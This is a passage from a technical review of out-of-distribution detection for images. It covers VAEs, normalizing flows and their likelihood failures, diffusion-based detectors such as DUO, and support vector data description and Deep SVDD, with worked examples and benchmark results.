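The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder, given codes drawn for x, assigns high probability to the true pixel values. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the image's codes is from the prior. For one code number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 when the distribution matches the prior and about 4.8 when μ = 3 and σ = 0.5. This penalty keeps the training codes in one known region, whereas a plain autoencoder can place them anywhere.

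The reconstruction term, the divergence term or the whole bound can serve as a novelty score. The reconstruction term can miss unfamiliar images because a VAE, like a plain autoencoder, may reconstruct them well. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) found that a VAE trained on greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also reconstructed handwritten digits well. The divergence term can flag a code far from the prior, but it misses an unfamiliar image whose code falls among the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD data, the estimated likelihood had an AUROC of 19.3% and a Mahalanobis distance in the latent space had 27.9%, both far worse than chance. Multiplying the divergence term by a constant β, which makes the model a β-VAE, did not help, as the likelihood's AUROC stayed between 15% and 20% for β from 0.1 to 10.

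### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list z of the same length. Training shapes f so that z follows a simple distribution p_z, normally a standard bell curve. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood:

p(x) = p_z(f(x)) · |det(∂f/∂x)|

The determinant measures how much f expands the space around x. Suppose x is a single number and f(x) = 2x. The input 0.5 becomes 1, where the standard bell curve has a density of 0.242. Since f doubles the length of every interval, the density at 0.5 is 2 × 0.242 = 0.484.

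Computing the determinant of an arbitrary network with 3,072 inputs would be slow. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow therefore consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the values, x_a, unchanged and updates the others, x_b:

y_b = (x_b + t) · exp(s)

A small network computes the shifts t and scales s from x_a alone, so the log-determinant of the layer's Jacobian is the sum of the scales.

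### Higher likelihoods for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for images it had not been trained on. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.39, so the house numbers had the higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood (1.83 bits per dimension) than clothing (2.96).

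VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-10. In Glow, the gap was present throughout training and remained after averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models. Flows with a constant volume factor had the same problem. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

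Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by the spread of the pixel values. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For example, if a model fits a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to its training data, inputs with mean 0 and variance 0.25 have a higher average log-density than the training data because they lie closer to the peak. Consistent with this explanation, reducing the contrast of the images raised their likelihood.

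### Density and probability

A region of high density can have low probability if its volume is small. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all its samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units away because there is far more volume at that distance. These samples lie in the typical set, the region where −log p(x) is close to its average value H.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that images of house numbers fall outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10. The model gives these images high densities but never generates anything like them. The paper's test therefore flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It averages −log p(x) over a group of M images and flags the group if the average differs from the model's entropy,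 H, by more than a threshold set on held-out in-distribution images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every group of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 groups. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, whose images are closer to the training data, flagging only about 20% of groups even with 150 images in each. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, also object that real inputs seldom arrive in groups that are entirely ID or entirely OOD.

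*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) distinguishes the density a model gives a single image from the probability in the region around it. Simple images vary in few directions, so a model can give them a high density while the region around them holds little probability. For example, a density of 50 over an interval 0.0001 wide gives a probability of 0.005. The paper adds to the likelihood threshold a second one, on the estimated number of directions in which data near an image can vary, and reports much better detection than with likelihood alone.

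The typical-set account remains disputed. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that later work attributed the results to errors in the fitted density instead. In one of the 2019 experiments, Glow was trained on celebrity faces, and the likelihoods of the faces and of the CIFAR photographs had almost the same distribution, so no test on likelihoods could separate them.

### Local patterns and simple images

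Kirichenko and colleagues trace the problem to what a flow learns. In a coupling layer, large scales s raise the likelihood, but they also magnify what remains of the hidden values x_b after the shift t. The flow therefore does best when −t accurately predicts x_b. Suppose a hidden pixel is 0.50 and the prediction is 0.49. Multiplying the remainder by 100 gives 1, a typical value for a standard normal distribution, and the scaling adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the log-likelihood. With a prediction of 0.30, the same scaling would give 20, which would lower the log-likelihood by about 200.

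Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can predict one from the others without representing what the picture shows. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily as those of clothing. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid whole halves of the image instead of the usual checkerboard of pixels, the flow still made accurate predictions, because an early layer stored information about one half in the other and later layers used it.

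The flows had enough capacity to give one dataset low likelihoods when trained explicitly to separate it from another, but ordinary training on ID images doesn't include that objective. Restricting the networks inside the coupling layers improved detection, and so did training the flow on high-level features instead of pixels.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured how much these models assign higher likelihoods to simpler images. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, the likelihood rose steadily. Across a wide range of datasets, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image. Ranking the images from smallest to largest compressed size, using a compressor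 never fitted to the training data, would therefore give almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest likelihood.

### Correcting the likelihood

Serrà and colleagues subtracted this compressed size, L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

In effect, the score compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 4.4 in the compressed file, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives scores of −1.0 for the photograph and −0.2 for the house number. The higher score marks the house number as more novel, even though the model assigns it a higher likelihood.

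With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% for SVHN and from 58.2% to 73.6% for CIFAR-100. Part of the CIFAR-100 result reflects overfitting, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as their ID examples, and even CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 61.8% against them. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the corrected AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 53.5%.

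Another correction divides the model's likelihood by that of a background model trained on randomly altered images, which should cancel the contribution of plain backgrounds. A third, WAIC, uses the disagreement between several separately trained models, but in 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance.

Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret for VAEs. It measures how much an image's estimated likelihood rises when the trained encoder is adjusted to suit that one image and the decoder is kept fixed. The regret should be small for a familiar image, since the trained encoder already handles such images well. The method depends on the VAE's narrow code. When they adjusted the decoder too, the network could fit any single image, and the AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing fell from 98.8% to 12.4%.

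The table gives AUROC figures, in per cent, from Xiao and colleagues for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction uses PNG compression.

| OOD images | Likelihood | Minus complexity | Background ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 19.3 | 91.2 | 26.5 | 87.5 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 46.5 | 64.1 | 44.7 | 71.4 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 49.4 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 69.1 |
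| Uniform colour | 25.8 | 100 | 47.0 | 97.4 |
| Random noise | 100 | 3.2 | 100 | 99.4 |

Likelihood regret is the only score here without a severe failure, though it is weak on faces and scenes, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10. The complexity correction fails on noise because the VAE separates noise from photographs by only 1.86 bits per dimension, while Glow separates them by 5.33. Noise compresses so poorly that subtracting its file size more than cancels the VAE's gap.

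*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that such corrections still reduce the model to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood of the whole image. Diffusion models provide more measurements because they give outputs for the same image at many noise levels.

### Adding noise, denoising and comparing

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. Its likelihood is no more reliable as a score. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the bound on this likelihood, especially through the terms for low noise levels. Most diffusion-based detectors have therefore measured how well the model reconstructs an input.

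The procedure starts by mixing the image x with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x + β_t ε

With α_t = 0.8 and β_t = 0.6, a pixel of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 give a noisy pixel of −0.2. The network then estimates the clean image from the noisy image x_t, and the detector computes the squared distance between this estimate and the original. It repeats this at several noise levels and combines the errors. Almost any image should come back nearly unchanged after light noise, because most of it is still intact. Heavy noise destroys detail that the network has to fill in using patterns from the training data, so an unfamiliar image should change more.

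Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why this can fail even with a perfect denoiser. They split the average error on OOD images, minus the average error on ID images, into two parts:

Δ = (U_OOD − U_ID) + M

U_OOD and U_ID are the errors of the best possible denoisers for OOD and ID images. M is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images, and it is never negative. But if the OOD images are much easier to denoise, U_OOD − U_ID can be negative enough to outweigh M.

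A denoiser trained on ID data can reconstruct OOD inputs more accurately than ID inputs, just as inputs close to the peak of a density have higher likelihoods. In a one-dimensional example, the inputs have mean 0, with a variance of 1 for ID data and 0.25 for OOD data, and the added noise has variance 1. The best ID denoiser halves the noisy value and has an average squared error of 0.5. The best OOD denoiser multiplies it by 0.2 and has an error of 0.2. Using the ID denoiser on OOD inputs raises their error by 0.1125 to 0.3125, which is still well below 0.5.

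Javid and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as out-of-distribution data. The mismatch M cancelled only 18% to 51% of the advantage the SVHN images had from being easier to denoise.

### What DUO's sensitivity spectrum measures

DUO adds a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image. Suppose the ID data consist only of the numbers −1 and 1, and the OOD input is 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser outputs roughly their average, so it reconstructs the OOD input almost perfectly and the ID inputs badly. However, its output changes fastest around 0, because a small change in the noisy input there changes how likely each of the two numbers is.

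A formula known as Miyasawa's identity makes the connection exact for an ideal denoiser D:

Cov[x | x_t] = (β_t² / α_t) · ∂D/∂x_t

The left-hand side is the remaining uncertainty about the clean image, and ∂D/∂x_t describes how the output responds to changes in the input. For ID data on two parallel sheets and OOD data halfway between them, Javid and colleagues prove that this uncertainty is greater on average for the OOD data at every intermediate noise level, even where the OOD data has the lower reconstruction error. An input far beyond either sheet would not be ambiguous in this way, but it would have a large reconstruction error, so the two scores complement each other.

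DUO measures a real network's sensitivity by nudging the noisy image forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and recording how the activations at one intermediate layer change. It collects these responses in a matrix and adds up the three largest eigenvalues, which are the strengths of the three dominant patterns of response. DUO uses an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel these responses before they reach the output. The theorem concerns the output of an ideal denoiser, so the support for using intermediate layers is mainly experimental.

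DUO needs no OOD examples to choose its settings. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best distinguishes ordinary ID images from rotated or flipped copies, and the noise levels at which ID scores vary least. It then rescales both scores using ID data and takes a weighted average.

### How much DUO gains

Javid and colleagues used each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as ID data, with the other three as OOD data. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of DUO and three earlier diffusion-based detectors on five of the twelve pairs. DDPM-OOD measures reconstruction, DiffPath measures the path an image takes as it turns into noise, and EigenScore measures the uncertainty that remains after denoising.

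| ID data | OOD data | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 72.9 | 81.0 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 61.8 | 55.4 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 46.2 | 47.5 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 49.6 | 88.7 | 42.7 | 54.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.6 | 32.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 81.7 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 89.7 |

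DUO averages 5.9 points higher than EigenScore, the best earlier method, and runs more than 30 times faster. Most of the gain comes from far-OOD pairs. The two methods perform almost equally on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and DUO is barely better than chance on CIFAR-100 against faces. DDPM-OOD reaches 94.4% on SVHN, so some reconstruction scores avoid the reversal that Javid and colleagues found in the plain squared error.

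With larger photographs of faces as ID data and animal faces and microscope images as OOD data, DUO averaged 99.9%, compared with 82.6% for GEPC, another diffusion-based detector. On a separate near-OOD benchmark, its lead over EigenScore was smaller, at 83.5% to 79.4%.

### Scoring the path into noise

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) detect OOD images without reconstructing them. They turn an image into noise in five steps and record the network's noise estimate at each one. These estimates describe the direction of the path, and their changes from step to step describe its curvature. The score combines the size of the summed estimates with the size of the summed changes. They then fit a smooth curve to the scores of held-out ID images to identify unusually high or low scores.

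The diffusion model need not be trained on the ID data. One version used a single model per image type, trained on a large medical dataset, and fitted only the final curve to each new task. It averaged an AUROC of 83.3% for near-OOD and 93.7% for far-OOD images, compared with 75.8% and 77.4% for a reconstruction-based diffusion model. Retraining for each task gave 77.8% and 98.3%. The training data still mattered. For unseen types of blood cell, the AUROC was 89.6% with a model trained on tissue images and 59.7% with one trained on ImageNet.

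Abdi and colleagues tested only medical images, so their figures aren't directly comparable with DUO's. DiffPath, which they built on, gives some indication of how such scores behave on photographs. It beat DUO by 34 points at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from faces, but with SVHN's house numbers as the in-distribution data, it ranked most faces as more familiar than the house numbers.

### Enclosing the codes of a VAE

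None of these diffusion-based detectors uses class labels. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a VAE that is also the classifier. They adopted Zhou's principle that an ID input should have both a code inside a known region and a small reconstruction error. Each class has a prototype, a learned point in the latent space, and the model picks the class with the nearest one. The logit for class k depends on the distance d_k to its prototype:

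ℓₖ = −(dₖ / 2)²

The pull towards a prototype is proportional to the distance, with a slope of 0.05 at a distance of 0.1 and 2 at a distance of 4. Training can therefore keep the codes of a class close together without collapsing them to a single point, which would erase the detail needed for reconstruction. The divergence term compares each code with a normal distribution around the prototype instead of one shared prior. For reconstruction, the model uses LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on another network's features. The novelty score is the larger of two rescaled numbers, one based on distances to the prototypes and the other on reconstruction.

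On MNIST, the AUROC was 99.9% for near-OOD and 100% for far-OOD images. It fell to 80.0% and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where CIFAR-100 images mostly landed between the prototypes, and to 65.3% and 74.2% on CIFAR-100. The model also classified only 48.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.1% for a standard classifier. It was more useful on a railway dataset of trains and people filmed from a commuter train, where its AUROC of 88.8% was among the best of the methods tested and its classification accuracy was similar to theirs. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute this to the similar camera angles, weather and lighting throughout the footage, which make it easier to fit each class into one compact region.

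## One-class descriptions: enclosing the training data in a boundary

A density model gives a value to every possible input, but a detector only has to decide which inputs to accept. A one-class description makes that decision directly, using a boundary around the training data. Fitting the boundary requires no other examples. The simplest boundary is a sphere, which needs only a centre and a radius.

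### The smallest sphere

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, proposed finding the smallest sphere that holds most of the data. Their method, now called support vector data description (SVDD), chooses a centre c, a radius R and a slack value ξᵢ for each of the n training inputs:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ||φ(xᵢ) − c||² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The function φ turns an input into a point in a feature space. In the simplest case it leaves the input unchanged. The slack is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², so it is zero for every point inside the sphere. If R² = 4, a training point at a squared distance of 9 has a slack of 5.

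The constant C sets how heavily the objective penalises points outside the sphere. If the centre stays fixed, lowering R² by a small amount reduces the objective by that amount but adds C times as much for each point outside. Shrinking the sphere therefore lowers the objective as long as fewer than 1/C points are outside. With 1,000 training inputs and C = 0.02, at most 50 of them, or 5%, end up outside. Many papers set this maximum share directly and call it ν, where ν = 1/(Cn).

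Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, analysed extreme values of C. If C is above 1, leaving out even one point adds more to the penalty than it removes from the squared radius, so the sphere encloses all the training data, including any errors in it. If C is below 1/n, shrinking the sphere always lowers the objective. The radius then falls to zero, the centre is the mean of the data, and the description rejects every input that is not exactly at the centre.

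For values of C between these extremes, the best centre is a weighted average of the training points, c = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), with weights αᵢ that lie between 0 and C and add up to 1. Points inside the sphere have a weight of zero. The points with positive weights lie on the boundary or outside it. They are called support vectors, and they are the only training points needed to score new inputs.

### Kernels and the one-class support vector machine

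Few datasets are round, so SVDD usually applies a φ that bends the space first. It never has to compute φ itself, because the distances depend only on products of the form φ(x)·φ(x′), and a function called a kernel, k(x, x′), gives these products directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ||x − x′||²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance from the centre is then

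||φ(x) − c||² = 1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The last term is the same for every x, so an input scores low if it is close to support vectors with large weights.

If the training inputs are the numbers 0 and 4, the smallest "sphere" without a kernel is the interval from 0 to 4. Its centre, 2, counts as the most typical input, even though it is the point in the interval farthest from the training inputs. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, each training input has a weight of 0.5 and a squared distance of about 0.5 from the centre. The input 2 has a kernel value of only 0.018 with each of them, so its squared distance is about 1.46 and it falls outside the sphere. With many training inputs around 0 and around 4, one sphere in the feature space could correspond to two separate intervals in the original space. If γ is too large, the boundary fits tightly around each training input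 and excludes nearly everything else, and if it is too small, the boundary also encloses the gap between the two groups.

The one-class support vector machine uses a flat boundary instead of a sphere. It looks for the plane that separates the mapped data from the origin by the widest margin:

minimise ½||w||² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The one-class SVM flags an input when w·φ(x) < ρ. With a Gaussian kernel, it is equivalent to SVDD because every φ(x) has length 1. The squared distance from the SVDD centre c is then 1 + ||c||² − 2c·φ(x). Requiring this to be at most R² is the same as requiring c·φ(x) to be at least (1 + ||c||² − R²)/2, which gives a flat boundary in feature space, as in the one-class SVM. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) add in *Deep One-Class Classification* that this boundary approaches a contour of the data's density as the training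 set grows.

Kernel methods have two weaknesses with images. The computation they require grows at least with the square of the number of training examples, and a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels treats two photographs as similar only if their pixels match.

### Deep SVDD

Ruff and colleagues replaced the kernel with a neural network trained to make the sphere small. Deep SVDD fixes the centre c and adjusts the network's weights W to minimise

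L = (1/n) Σᵢ ||φ(xᵢ; W) − c||² + (λ/2) Σₗ ||Wₗ||²

The first term pulls every training example towards the centre. The second is ordinary weight decay, summed over the layers. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, S(x) = ||φ(x) − c||², which requires one pass through the network and no stored training examples. A second version keeps the radius and the slack penalty, so a few bad training examples can stay outside the sphere.

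To choose the centre, Ruff and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on the same data and used its encoder as the starting network. They passed training data through this network once, averaged the outputs and fixed c at that average. Other centres gave similar results, but training was faster and more reliable with a centre close to the initial outputs.

Suppose the starting network maps four training images to (3, 1), (1, 1), (2, 3) and (2, −1). Their average, (2, 1), becomes the centre. The squared distances from it are 1, 1, 4 and 4, so the first term of the loss, which is their mean, is 2.5. After training, the images map to (2.1, 1), (1.9, 1), (2, 1.2) and (2, 0.8). The squared distances fall to 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, and the first term falls to 0.025. A test image that maps to (2.1, 1.1) scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, within the range of the training images. Another that maps to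 (2.3, 1.4) scores 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, about six times the highest training score, so it looks unfamiliar.

The alarm threshold can differ from the radius of the sphere. In *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection*, Pinsolle, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026) set it on held-out target-free signals to give a false-alarm rate of 1%. In tests on simulated radar signals, SVDD and Deep SVDD both beat a standard detector when the background echoes followed a bell curve. When the echoes were more erratic, both methods beat it only for signals above about 11 decibels.

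### Collapse

In the example, training moved all four images ten times closer to the centre. A network could achieve the same loss by moving every image ten times closer, including unfamiliar ones. The scores would keep the same order, so detection would be no better than before training. In the extreme case, called hypersphere collapse, the network maps every input to the centre. The first term of the loss and every novelty score are then zero.

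Ruff and colleagues proved that certain designs, such as a trainable centre, make collapse an optimal solution. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every input, and training can move the centre to that output.

Bias terms also allow collapse, even with a fixed centre c. A layer with a bias computes σ(Wz + b), where z is its input, W its weights, b its bias and σ the activation function. If W is zero, the layer outputs σ(b) for every image, and later layers can turn this constant into c. In a ReLU network without biases, zero weights give an output of zero. With the centre at (2, 1), every image would then be at a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5, worse than the 2.5 before training.

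Bounded activation functions can recreate a bias. For example, a sigmoid unit's output never exceeds 1. Suppose one pixel has a value of at least 0.1 in every training image, and its weight is 100. The unit then receives at least 10 and outputs more than 0.9999 for every image, so the next layer can use that output as a constant. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so a large weight magnifies the differences between images instead of erasing them.

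These bans make the network less flexible. Without biases, a ReLU unit's threshold is fixed at zero, and doubling every pixel value doubles the network's output. This scaling prevents the network from mapping both an image and its brighter copy to the same non-zero centre, but it also lets brightness alone change the novelty score. Even with the bans, the network can partially collapse, keeping some variation but discarding the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

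### The 2018 results

Ruff and colleagues trained on one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 at a time and used the other nine as anomalies. On MNIST, the AUROC of Deep SVDD averaged 94.8% over the ten digits, compared with 91.3% for kernel SVDD and about 90% for a convolutional autoencoder. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD brought no overall gain over kernel SVDD. Both averaged 64.8%, and the autoencoder averaged 59.4%. Kernel SVDD had a small advantage in these comparisons, because Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel parameter γ using some labelled test images.

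Deep SVDD's CIFAR-10 results also vary widely around their average. It reached 75.9% for ships but only 50.8% for birds, which is close to chance. Kernel methods did better than Deep SVDD on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues suggest that comparing whole images works for these classes because their photographs share a similar overall layout or colour, such as a truck between street and sky.

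They also trained on 780 images of stop signs and tried to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 80.3% and the autoencoder 79.1%. This difference is weak evidence that Deep SVDD is better, because the test set had only 20 adversarial images and the spread between runs was about three points.

Some of Deep SVDD's performance comes from the autoencoder that supplies its starting weights. Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, cut the autoencoder's pretraining from 150 passes through the data to 10, and the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 59.8%, five points below the 2018 figure. Using a related method to push labelled anomalies away from the centre did not raise the average. Daniel and colleagues conclude that the sphere loss has no effect on detection, but the experiment supports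 only the weaker conclusion that the loss cannot make up for poor starting features.

### Training the autoencoder and the sphere together

If the decoder stays in place, a collapsed network can no longer reach a loss of zero. Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, trained an autoencoder and a sphere around its codes together. The same quantity serves as the training loss and the novelty score:

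S(x) = ||x̂ − x||² + γ||z − c||²

Here z is the latent code, x̂ is the reconstruction, and γ is now a constant that balances the two terms. If every image had the same code, the decoder would produce the same output for all of them and reconstruct most of them badly. The network can therefore keep its biases, and training can move the centre. In each batch, 90% of the examples update the network and the other 10% update the centre. Hojjati and Armanfard set γ before training to the average ratio of the two terms in randomly initialised networks, which gave 0.75 for MNIST and 5.22 for CIFAR-10.

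*DASVDD* had an average AUROC of 97.7% on MNIST, 92.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 66.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8%, 84.8% and 64.8% for Deep SVDD. Some of the difference may come from the networks, because *DASVDD* used fully connected layers and Deep SVDD used convolutional ones. Hojjati and Armanfard acknowledge that Deep SVDD was by then considerably weaker than methods designed for images.

The reconstruction term does not prevent shrinkage, though. If the encoder divides every code by 1,000 and the decoder multiplies it by 1,000, the reconstructions stay the same while the sphere term almost vanishes. In the training curves, the total loss did become almost equal to the reconstruction loss after the first few steps. The sphere still seems to have helped, since a plain autoencoder with the same architecture averaged 91.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on Fashion-MNIST.

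### Uniformly scaling flows

Normalizing flows can penalise shrinkage directly. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* that, for one family of flows, maximum-likelihood training amounts to Deep SVDD with a different penalty on the weights.

A uniformly scaling flow expands or shrinks volumes by the same factor everywhere. Setting the input-dependent scales s of a coupling layer to zero leaves only the shifts t, which move points without changing volumes. Linear layers then determine the overall volume factor D = |det(∂f/∂x)|, which depends on the weights but not on the input.

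The derivation starts from the likelihood of a flow f:

−log p(x) = −log p_z(f(x)) − log D

Let p_z be a bell curve centred on c with a variance of ½ in every direction. Its density is proportional to exp(−||z − c||²), so

−log p(x) = ||f(x) − c||² − log D + constant

Averaging over the training data and dropping the constant, which does not affect training, gives

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ||f(xᵢ) − c||² − log D

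The first term is the Deep SVDD loss. The second term replaces weight decay and prevents collapse, because −log D grows without limit as D approaches zero.

A flow that only multiplies a single number by a factor a shows the balance between the two terms. If the data have mean 0 and variance 1 and c is 0, the loss is a² − ln a. The Deep SVDD term, a², is smallest when the flow collapses at a = 0. The −ln a term penalizes shrinking, so the full loss is lowest at a = 0.71, where it is about 0.85, and rises to 2.31 at a = 0.1 and 6.91 at a = 0.001.

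The opposite problem can occur if the data are very thin in some direction, as the manifold assumption implies. The flow can then stretch that direction enormously, which raises D but hardly moves the training points away from the centre. Abu Zaid and colleagues limit this stretching by adding a penalty that keeps the volume factor close to 1.

Because D is constant, ranking inputs by their distance from the centre is the same as ranking them by the flow's density. Deep SVDD does not guarantee this. Abu Zaid and colleagues give an extreme example in which the data follow a bell curve around 0 in three dimensions, the centre is 0, and the map is F(x) = 1/(10||x||). An input at distance 1 from the peak maps to 0.1 and an input at distance 5 maps to 0.02, so the less likely input gets the lower novelty score, even though the average loss is only 0.01. A ReLU network without biases could not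 compute this function, because its output grows with its input, but the example shows that a low loss does not guarantee a sensible ranking.

They also trained Deep SVDD and two kinds of flow on data from two bell-shaped clusters of different shapes, in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. The uniformly scaling flow was the only model for which distance from the centre kept rising as the true density fell, and this held up to 128 dimensions. Deep SVDD showed no clear relation between distance and density in two dimensions.

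The experiments on photographs used modified versions of three existing detectors for defects in manufactured objects. Each detector fits a flow to features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for whole images, in per cent, with the spread over three runs.

| Dataset | Detector | Original flow | Uniformly scaling flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | FastFlow | 91.3 ± 1.5 | 91.0 ± 0.9 |
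| MVTec AD | U-Flow | 92.7 ± 4.6 | 94.5 ± 0.6 |
| MVTec AD | CFlow | 72.5 ± 12.8 | 90.8 ± 1.1 |
| VisA | FastFlow | 88.0 ± 1.7 | 87.7 ± 0.6 |
| VisA | U-Flow | 84.6 ± 6.7 | 85.6 ± 0.6 |
| VisA | CFlow | 82.5 ± 8.3 | 88.4 ± 0.9 |

The new flows made every detector more consistent, but they raised the average substantially only for CFlow, which had been unstable. On metal nuts, for example, the original CFlow averaged 32.6% with a spread of 42.6 points, and the modified one averaged 99.3% with a spread of 0.2. Abu Zaid and colleagues did not tune the detectors for each class, and doing so might have improved some of the original runs. Almost all of CFlow's gain came from removing the input-dependent scales. FastFlow also needed the added linear layers and scored about seven points lower without them.

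These experiments compare flows with other flows, so they do not show how much the new term would improve Deep SVDD on photographs. Even a faithful ranking by density does not prevent the failures of likelihood, which Nalisnick and colleagues also found in flows with a constant volume factor.

### Using labelled anomalies

Labelled examples of anomalies provide another defence against collapse. *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) had already used them in kernel SVDD. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Deep SVDD with two spheres around the same centre. Normal examples should lie inside the smaller sphere, whose squared radius is R², and anomalies outside the larger one, whose squared radius is R² + ρ². The loss penalises examples on the wrong side and rewards a small R² and a large ρ². If a network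 maps everything to one point, it cannot separate the two groups, so widening the margin does not lower its loss.

Training also learns the centre and the radius. Expanding the distance gives

||φ(x) − c||² − R² = ||φ(x)||² + w·φ(x) + b, where w = −2c and b = ||c||² − R²

So w and b can be the weights and bias of an ordinary final layer, and we can convert them back into a centre and radius. Yang and colleagues fix the length of c at 1, so the conversion is c = −w/2 and R² = 1 − b.

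Their method averaged an AUROC of 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 64.8% and 90.3% for Deep SVDD. But its training data included 10% of the anomalies, labelled as such. For CIFAR-10, that is about 4,500 images, nearly as many as the 5,000 normal ones, and they came from the same nine classes as the test anomalies. A kernel method that also learned from labelled anomalies is a fairer comparison, and it averaged 70.9% on CIFAR-10. The 12.5-point lead suggests that the deep network helps, but the test does not show how well either method detects kinds of anomaly absent from training.

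### One sphere for many classes

Most of these image tests treat a single class as normal, but a classifier has several. Suppose the feature vectors of two classes fill two discs of radius 1, centred on (0, 0) and (4, 0). The smallest circle around both has its centre at (2, 0) and a radius of 3. Its area is 9π, and the classes fill 2π of that, so 78% of the accepted region is empty. The circle's centre lies in the gap between the classes, and a single mean of latent codes can fall in such a gap too. The empty fraction grows with the number of dimensions, and in ten dimensions the enclosing sphere has about 29,500 times the volume of the two classes combined.

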